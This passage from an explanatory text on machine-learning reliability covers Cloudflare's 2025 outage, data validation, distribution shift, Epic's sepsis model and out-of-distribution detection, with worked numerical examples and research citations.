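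Ordinary users can still run into the problem. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a fort-building game, but correctly described a library of icons when the prompt said "fort awesome". The team's repair leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces the token for a problem string with several better-trained tokens that spell the same text. A search done in advance finds the best replacement for each token, and the software looks it up when a request arrives.

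The method repaired 85% of the failing tokens on average and did not affect the others. Deleting the rules that create the bad tokens was simpler but made the problem worse. For example, removing "rastructure" from one model's vocabulary also broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it. On practical tasks with glitch tokens in the input, Tang and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 45% to 68%. Developers have to repeat the search whenever the model's weights change.

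### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. A file lists the model's features, the traits it uses for this prediction, and at the time Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. In its postmortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare (2025) gives the sequence of events:

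1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some underlying tables.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name but did not specify which database to look in. It now found the same columns in a second place, and the number of rows more than doubled.
3. The Bot Management software reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and the postmortem does not explain the difference.
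4. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The new proxy checked the limit, but its code did not handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

The older proxy kept running, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors, while customers who did not use it noticed nothing. The blocking rules treated the zero as a real score, as can happen with a placeholder such as −999.

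The server errors on the newer proxy did more damage than the identical scores on the older one, but they were easier to detect. An automated test found them at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline. If every customer had still been on the older proxy, server errors would not have risen, and Cloudflare might have learned of the problem from customers whose visitors could not get in. An alarm on the scores could have caught it, since requests in normal traffic do not all get the same score.

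The cause of the crash was still hard to find. The permission change reached the database cluster gradually, so some new files were good and others bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 they switched two internal services to the older proxy because the fault did less harm there. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had sent out an earlier, working version by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

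### Cloudflare's remedies

On 5 December 2025, another instant configuration change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes the programme of repairs that followed. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses a change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare already released software this way, but data files and settings had usually reached the whole network within seconds.

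Cloudflare's software now also keeps its last-known-good configuration when a file is unreadable, which the company calls failing stale. If there is no usable earlier version, each product either fails open, letting traffic through without the feature, or fails closed, stopping the traffic. Bot Management fails open, because Cloudflare considers a period without bot detection better than an outage.

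Under a new internal rule at Cloudflare, services "MUST validate that upstream dependencies are in an expected state before processing." AI code reviewers flag code that may break such rules, and a person must then check it. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the code behind both outages before release.

These measures work best when a fault is obvious. A file with 190 features, many of them duplicates, would be under the limit and might load without an error. If engineers monitored only server errors during a gradual release, they could also miss the zero scores from the older proxy. Cloudflare also can't use an old feature file indefinitely, because it updates the file to keep up with new kinds of bots.

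### Data validation

Data validation compares data with explicit expectations before a model uses the data. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in the input can cancel out the benefits of a better algorithm. Colyer reports in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* that Google's system checks petabytes of data a day.

The expectations are usually written as a schema, which lists each field's type, its permitted values and whether it is required. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) gives the example of a column called "Fare" that should contain decimal numbers. The check stops the job if the column is missing or contains whole numbers, or if the data includes a column that the schema does not list. A schema can also require every name to be unique, which would have caught the duplicates in Cloudflare's feature file.

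*Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* notes that many data sources have no schema. Tools such as TensorFlow Data Validation can create one from earlier data and apply it to later data, according to *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025). Someone still has to review the schema, because if the earlier data contain −999, a range inferred from them will include it.

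Checks can also use summary statistics for a whole batch. TensorFlow's list of anomalies includes a yes/no field, stored as 0 or 1, whose largest value is above 1. The tool can find this error from the maximum alone, without comparing every row with the schema.

### Reject, clip or impute

When a value fails a check, the software can reject it, clip it to the nearest permitted value, or impute it, which means replacing it with an estimate. Suppose the price model accepts areas from 50 to 200 m² and receives 1,076 for the 100 m² house. Rejecting the value gives no price and makes the problem visible. Clipping it to 200 gives 650,000, about the same as the decision tree. Imputing a typical area of 110 m² gives 380,000, which is close to the correct 350,000, but only because this house is about the typical size.

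Clipping makes sense when a value is slightly too high and the true quantity is probably near the limit, as with a noisy sensor. It works poorly when the units change, because every house would be treated as 200 m². Clipping activations inside a network carries less of this risk, because one corrupted activation is only a small part of the calculation, while the area is this model's only input.

The live system has to impute missing values the same way as in training. If training replaced missing areas with 110 but the live system uses zero, the formula gives 50,000 for every house with a missing area. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* warns that default values can change predictions unexpectedly. A separate input that marks the value as missing can help if the training data included it. The software should record each clipped or imputed value so that the repair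 doesn't hide the underlying fault.

The right response also depends on how many values fail. Rejecting one bad record in a million affects one customer, but if a supplier changes its units, rejecting every record causes an outage. In that case, engineers need to stop the faulty feed and, where possible, return to the last data that passed. Cloudflare's limit of 200 features worked as a check, but the outage happened because the new proxy had no safe way to handle a file that exceeded the limit.

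### What a range check misses

Suppose the engineers set the house price model's input check to accept areas from 10 to 1,000 m², and a user enters an area in square feet by mistake. The check rejects the entry for a 100 m² house, which is 1,076 square feet. It accepts the entry for a 50 m² house, which is 538 square feet, and the model then predicts a price of 1,664,000 instead of 200,000. The check misses this error for every house smaller than about 93 m².

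A range of 50 to 200 m² would catch the mistake for every house of the sizes used in training, because even the smallest measures 538 square feet. But it would also reject a house that really measures 250 m², for which the formula might give an accurate price. Other fields can help separate the two cases, since an area of 538 m² is suspicious for a one-bedroom flat. A data format that requires a unit with every area would remove the ambiguity.

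Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues warn in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that even subtle changes in the input can make a model behave unpredictably. Comparing training data with live data can reveal changes that leave every value in range. If the average area was 110 square metres in training and one supplier in ten switches to square feet, the average recorded value rises to about 217. But a single listing in the wrong unit would hardly change the average.

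Engineers can also run the same records through the training and live versions of the preprocessing software and compare the results. *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2026) found that practitioners write such checks to catch training-serving skew, where the two versions produce different data. If the live version converts areas to square feet by mistake, a flat of 50 square metres comes out as 50 in the training version and 538 in the live one. The check would not catch a supplier's switch to square feet, because both versions would receive 538.

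## How a changed environment lowers accuracy

A model can lose accuracy even when all its inputs are correct and in range, because the patterns it learned in training may not hold where or when people use it.

### Clues that stop working

A model learns to rely on whatever predicts the right answer in its training data, whether or not that works elsewhere. *HSFM* (2026) describes MetaShift, a benchmark that tests for this with photographs of cats and dogs. All 611 cats in the training set are on sofas or beds, and all 512 dogs are on benches or bikes, so a model could label every training picture correctly by recognising only what the animal is on. In the test pictures, both cats and dogs appear with shelves, which never occur in the training set, so the object no longer indicates which animal is in the picture.

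Researchers call a clue like the sofa in a cat photo a shortcut. Routine tests seldom expose shortcuts, because engineers usually test a model on images set aside from the same collection, where the shortcut also works. Adding another thousand photos of cats on sofas would only make the shortcut look more reliable, while adding some photos of cats on benches would weaken it.

### Cases that were rare in training

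Training usually minimises the average error, so rare cases have little influence on the result. Suppose a pedestrian detector learned from 9,800 daytime images and 200 taken at night, and it errs on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. On the same mixture as in training, its average error is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%

If 40% of the images in use come from night driving, the error rises to

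0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%

The detector is as good as before on each kind of image, but it makes six times as many mistakes.

### Fewer true cases, more false alarms

When an outcome becomes rarer, a model's alarms can become much less useful. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90% of people who have a disease and clears 95% of people who don't. The table shows the test's results for 10,000 patients when the prevalence, the share who have the disease, falls from 10% to 1%.

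| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The share of correct alarms is called the positive predictive value (PPV). With a prevalence of π, it is

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The model is unchanged, but its overall accuracy rises from 94.5% to 95.0% because it is right more often about healthy people than about ill ones, and healthy people now make up a larger share of the cases. An engineer who monitored only accuracy would see an improvement.

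A model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days also became less accurate. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's scores from 2016 and 2020 with what happened to more than five million veterans in each period. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of patients flagged as high-risk who had one of these outcomes, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, resulting in about 18,000 more false positives.

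The study counted the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high-risk. That group stays the same size when fewer people go into hospital, so more of its members must be false positives. If the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 values, the lower prevalence would still have reduced the PPV to about 14.9%, which accounts for most of the drop.

Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 of the model's inputs, including telehealth use and office visits, mostly after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Retraining the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift did not reduce the drift, which fits the base-rate explanation. The model's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both periods, even though the true rate had fallen. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that veterans were healthier, since people may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic.

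### Reweighting the old data

If only the mixture of inputs has changed, engineers can use old labelled data to estimate a model's error in the new setting. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) the model's average loss, or error, on that input. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

E_Q[loss] = Σₓ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × ℓ(x) = E_P[(q(x)/p(x)) · loss]

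The left side is the average loss in use, and the right side is an average over training data with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x), a method called importance weighting. For the pedestrian detector, a night image has a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20 and a daytime image a weight of 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61. The weighted average error over the old images is 8.6%, the same as the error in use. Estimating the weights takes only unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Engineers can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes on night images count for more.

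The estimate becomes less precise when a few examples have large weights. Here, 200 night images carry 40% of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 1,200, so the 10,000 weighted images give an estimate about as precise as 1,200 unweighted ones would.

If the training set had no night images, p(x) would be zero for them and the weight would be undefined, so reweighting daytime images cannot show how the model performs at night.

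The method also fails if P(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels, has changed. The full weight for an input and its label is

q(x,y)/p(x,y) = [q(x)/p(x)] × [q(y|x)/p(y|x)]

The simpler formula works under covariate shift because the last factor is 1. Under concept shift, that factor differs from 1, and estimating it requires new labels. In the earlier example of swapping the names "cat" and "dog", every weight q(x)/p(x) is 1, so the simpler formula would wrongly predict no change in accuracy.

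For label shift, the weights depend on the label instead and equal q(y)/p(y). In the disease example, people with the disease have a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and everyone else has a weight of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Applying these weights to the 900 correct alarms and 450 false alarms gives 90 and 495, as in the table.

This requires the new prevalence, which a hospital may not know yet. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, mention a method called Black Box Shift Estimation, which works it out from the model's own predictions. In the example, the share of patients flagged is

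a = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), so π = (a − 0.05)/0.85

If the model starts to flag 5.85% of patients instead of 13.5%, the prevalence has fallen to 1%, provided that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. If the disease has also begun to cause different symptoms, this estimate will be wrong.

### Language that changes its meaning

In online comment moderation, P(y|x) changes because people adopt coded language, so a harmless word can become an insult. Xin and colleagues trained a moderation model on earlier comments from Civil Comments and tested it on later ones. It caught 84.5% of the toxic comments, and 87.8% after an update with recent examples. They also tested a model trained on one collection of comments on DynaHate, a set of hate-speech examples. It caught 71.1% before the update and 85.2% after it.

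The updates used labelled examples that the model was likely to get wrong, with an emphasis on toxic comments it would miss. The results don't show how much of the problem came from words with new meanings and how much from unfamiliar topics or styles. DynaHate was also designed to be difficult for models, so results on it overstate the effect of ordinary drift.

### Epic's first sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe response to infection damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

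*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5.

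The move to a new hospital explains only part of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, points out that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted, so the two results measure partly different things.

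The first model also probably used a shortcut. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. A warning that depends on that suspicion tells the doctor little new. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a performance figure of 87% for the model, which fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

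Results also varied a lot between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites, and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where 4–5% did. The kind of patient probably matters more than the prevalence of sepsis, which doesn't directly affect AUROC because each comparison is between one patient who has sepsis and one who doesn't. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other problems.

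### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that is built from decision trees and can be retrained by hospitals on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had adapted the new version to their own patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

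Most alerts were still false. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or receive many more false alerts.

Local retraining may not account for all of the improvement. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86, reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. But this figure uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and from the whole stay otherwise. Clinicians can't know in advance when those eight hours will be. When the researchers instead tested whether scores throughout each stay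 predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the same region. The model's AUROC was 0.89 per visit and 0.84 for individual predictions with an eight-hour limit. The two teams calculated the AUROC for individual predictions differently, so it is hard to say how much local training contributed.

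In the same study, the AUROC per visit ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis was used. That range is about as large as the differences between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues examined, so a hospital needs to test the model with the definition it uses in practice as well as on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance between March and August 2024, although the training records dated from early 2023, so a model doesn't necessarily get worse within a year or so.

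### Predictions that change the outcome

In the study by Wong and colleagues, doctors at the four health systems saw the model's alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both, so a false alert could help create a recorded case of sepsis and make the model look more accurate than it was. The effect was probably small, since the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version. In the studies by Tuttle and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues, the model ran silently, so its scores could not affect treatment.

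*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a model can alter the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the hospital withholds the machine and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance, and no one notices improvements in ECMO that might have saved these patients.

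A useful model can also appear to be wrong. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients develop the problem instead of 40. Anyone comparing predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model had predicted twice the actual risk. If engineers retrained it on these outcomes, it would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. Doctors might then treat fewer of them, and more would come to harm.

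Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which some wards use the model and others do not. These trials measure whether patients do better, which matters more than whether the predictions come true. But a trial can take years, and patients and treatments may change in the meantime. The researchers also recommend models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment. Building these models from ordinary records requires accounting for every important reason why some patients received the treatment and others did not.

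### From WILDS to aerial photographs

WILDS, a 2020 collection of test datasets, gave researchers a common way to measure shifts that occur in practice. It includes tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different years and regions. Xin and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can lose substantial accuracy in new settings even if they do well on data similar to their training set.

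Recent tests still show this problem. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced. Each test used only scene types found in both collections. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on held-out images from the training collection, then accuracy on the new collection.

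| Model | Tested on AID | Tested on UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

ResNet-18's error rate on UCMerced was almost nine times as high as on familiar images. The collections differ in geography, in how the images were taken and in other ways, so the experiment can't show which difference raised the error rate. The models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on familiar images but up to seven points apart on new ones, though the models ranked in the same order on both.

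### Do larger and more varied datasets solve the problem?

The stable order fits a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko credit it to Miller and colleagues in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026). Miller and colleagues observed that models with better accuracy on familiar data also tend to do better on shifted data. If this always held, developers could prepare a model for new conditions just by improving it on the data they already had, and a larger training set would usually improve accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

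*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) supports the pattern for nine models pretrained (trained in advance) on many other tables. On all three datasets tested, the models that scored higher on familiar data also tended to score higher after a shift, but the gap between the two scores remained. Scores fell about as much for models pretrained on real tables as for those pretrained on artificial ones, and the type of shift affected the size of the drop more than the choice of model did.

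Pretraining on large, varied collections of data has helped in medicine. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that it raised a radiology model's score for outlining structures from 70.4 to 74.9 on scans from new settings. The model kept 87.4% of its usual score in new settings without pretraining and 88.8% with it, so most of the gain came from the model improving everywhere. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) found that more pretraining data on brain activity helped most when the new recordings differed most from the old ones, for example in the placement of electrodes.

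*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites the EarthShift benchmark, which tested eight models pretrained on satellite images. When the images came from new places, sensors or times, the models' performance fell by roughly 15–20%. They were no more robust than models pretrained on ordinary photographs.

A larger model does not make up for a lack of varied data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers of increasing size on the satellite and tissue datasets from WILDS. On the satellite images, a 101-layer network did better than a 50-layer one, but even larger networks brought no further improvement. On the tissue slides, size had no effect.

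*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) placed text over images and measured how often Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, changed its answer. The version with 2 billion weights did so 25% of the time, and three larger versions did so 38–49% of the time. This is weak evidence that larger models are worse in new conditions, because the added text is artificial and an unchanged answer can still be wrong. The 2-billion-weight version was right only 36% of the time on the original images.

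*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* tests the effect of data size more directly. Rubachev and colleagues trained models on eight real datasets, including flight delays, bank fraud and delivery times, and increased the number of training examples from 10,000 to about 10 million. Below about a million examples, accuracy on familiar and shifted data mostly improved together. Above that, more data made neural networks on several datasets more accurate on familiar cases but less accurate on shifted ones. Models based on decision trees were less affected.

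The divergence depended on how the team chose the final model. Engineers usually train many versions and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. When the validation data came from the same period or source as the training data, this method favoured versions that closely fitted the old conditions. When the validation data came from conditions like those of the final test, such as a later period, accuracy on shifted data generally held steady or improved as the training set grew. Some models read the training examples as part of their input instead of learning new weights. Adding examples from conditions like those of the final test to their input raised accuracy but did not prevent the decline.

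More data helps with some causes of accuracy loss but not others. Night images can fill a gap in a pedestrian detector's training, and images of cats on benches can weaken a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. More examples from the same source as the original training data may do neither. A very large dataset can also make a model seem more robust than it is, because the test may resemble something the model has already seen, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. If the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes later, no amount of older data can cover the change.

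Validation data from the new conditions can guide the choice of model, but only once someone has labelled it, which can take months.

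## Recognising a single unfamiliar input

A model usually answers whatever it receives, so engineers can add a detector that decides whether each input resembles the training data closely enough. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the decision as a rule. The detector gives the input x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ:

accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, otherwise treat it as unfamiliar

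If the detector accepts the input, the system uses the model's answer; otherwise it abstains and hands the case to a person or a fallback. Engineers rarely have samples of the unfamiliar inputs they will meet, so they often set the detector's threshold using familiar data alone, for example at the value that accepts 95% of it.

The two standard measures of a detector are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, which earlier described how well a sepsis model ranked patients, is here the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the detector's threshold. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm. An FPR95 of 60% therefore means that the detector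 catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced as a baseline for later methods to improve on. According to the paper, this probability is a misleading measure of confidence because it can be high even for wrong answers. It can still be useful for ranking inputs.

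Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so adding 6 to all of them changes nothing. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes a score that keeps their overall size:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Lower energy means a more familiar input, because training tends to lower the energy of the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) shows that energy is closely related to the highest softmax probability, whose logarithm equals the highest logit plus the energy.

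Take a classifier for cats, dogs and horses, with invented logits in that order:

| Photograph | Logits | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 10, 2, 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| A cat and a dog together | 9, 9, 1 | 0.50 | −9.7 |
| An aeroplane | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −2.4 |
| A fox | 10, 2, 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |

For the aeroplane, the exponentials of the logits add up to 11.1, whose logarithm is 2.4. The softmax score ranks the aeroplane as more familiar than the picture of two animals, because the model splits the probability for that picture between cat and dog. The energy score correctly ranks the picture of two animals as more familiar. Neither score detects that the fox is unfamiliar, because it produces the same logits as a cat.

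Energy also has weaknesses. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits than others even when the evidence for them is no stronger, and corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data. In the ReLU networks described earlier, logits can also grow without limit far from the training data, so an absurd input can have a very low energy. The best choice of score varies with the network. In tests reported in *Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, the softmax score did best on a ResNet, energy on a MobileNet and the highest logit on a Swin Transformer.

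### Scores from the features

Other detectors use the features, which are the activations just before the last layer. Write h for an input's features, μ_c for the average features of class c in training, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class is

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

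With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. A difference of 2 therefore counts for more in a feature that varies less.

Nearest-neighbour distance is simpler:

‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. Suppose one feature is near −5 for photographs of cats' faces and near +5 for photographs of whole cats, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5. An input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so it looks more typical than any of the cat photographs, although its nearest neighbour is about 5 away. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake, but it requires the software to store training examples and search them for every request. This distance also gives all features equal weight unless engineers rescale them.

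Neither distance helps when the features don't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

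### Benchmark results

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the ImageNet photograph collection but with different methods. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the detectors. GRAM compares statistics of the activations in many layers.

| Detector | Correctly classified vs unfamiliar | Misclassified vs unfamiliar | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
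|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The softmax score often fails to distinguish familiar images that the model gets wrong from unfamiliar ones. This makes it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but an operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may still prefer it to GRAM, which is no better than chance at finding the model's mistakes on familiar images.

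No detector was best on every model. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but its results depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Detection improved with model accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. Above that, it got slightly worse on average, so a team that retrains a model to improve its accuracy needs to retest the detector.

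The choice of test images matters even more. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On NINCO, a set of photographs that resemble ImageNet's but show other things, the detector had an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 60.9%. On close-up pictures of textures, the figures were 96.7% and 18.2%. When the familiar data were small colour photographs and the unfamiliar data were handwritten digits, the AUROC was 100%. A high average can therefore come from easy test sets. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends choosing test data that represent the inputs the model could receive in use.

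Older scores do badly on many of these tests. Across 14 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 of over 60% for scores based on logits, which means most unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. The figure was above 92% for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. However, one of the two unfamiliar datasets used to test that model, SNLI, has the same task in simpler language, so the model may still answer correctly when those examples are accepted.

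The same difficulty arises with the aerial photographs described earlier. When Almansour and Tonguz applied ResNet-18 to the UCMerced collection, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.724 and an FPR95 of 83.0%. Mahalanobis distance had a better AUROC (0.773) but a worse FPR95 (85.4%), and it took 3.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the softmax score. The model still classified 84% of the new images correctly, so a perfect detector would have made the system abstain on many correct answers.

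### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

As with the disease test described earlier, most alarms are false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and 99,900 are familiar. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

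95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

With an FPR95 of 60%, closer to the results on difficult images, there would be 40 correct alarms and the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 0.8%. AUROC does not measure this share, so it would not reveal the problem. For half of the alarms to be correct at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

The detector may still be worth having. Of the 94,910 inputs it accepts, only five are unfamiliar, or about 1 in 19,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all inputs. Whether that justifies abstaining on 5% of ordinary requests depends on how disruptive each abstention is. A second look at a medical scan may take a few minutes, but a car can't hand over to a person for one in every twenty camera images.

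### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

A more basic objection concerns what training data can teach a detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper from 2022 that examined when this kind of learning is possible at all. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained on n familiar examples, satisfies

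average of [R(detector) − R(best)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

R is the expected loss on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and R(best) is the lowest loss any allowed detector could achieve. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every mixture considered.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always learn the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs if every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, because the two may overlap. Suppose 1 in 100 familiar photographs is too blurred to show anything. In one setting, unfamiliar photographs are common and nearly all of them are just as blurred, so rejecting blurred photographs is best. In another, no unfamiliar photographs are blurred, so accepting blurred photographs is best. The algorithm learns the same rule in both settings because the training data are the same, and that rule can't be best in both.

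Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but the number of possible images is so large that the result gives little indication of how much data a detector needs in practice.

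More encouragingly, Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, which fits the good benchmark scores on textures and digits. They conclude that different settings need different algorithms and that no detector will work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that earlier theory is too pessimistic because it requires uniform learnability, meaning one guarantee that covers all cases. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. They also give algorithms for the learnable cases. However, an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell in advance how much data will be enough.

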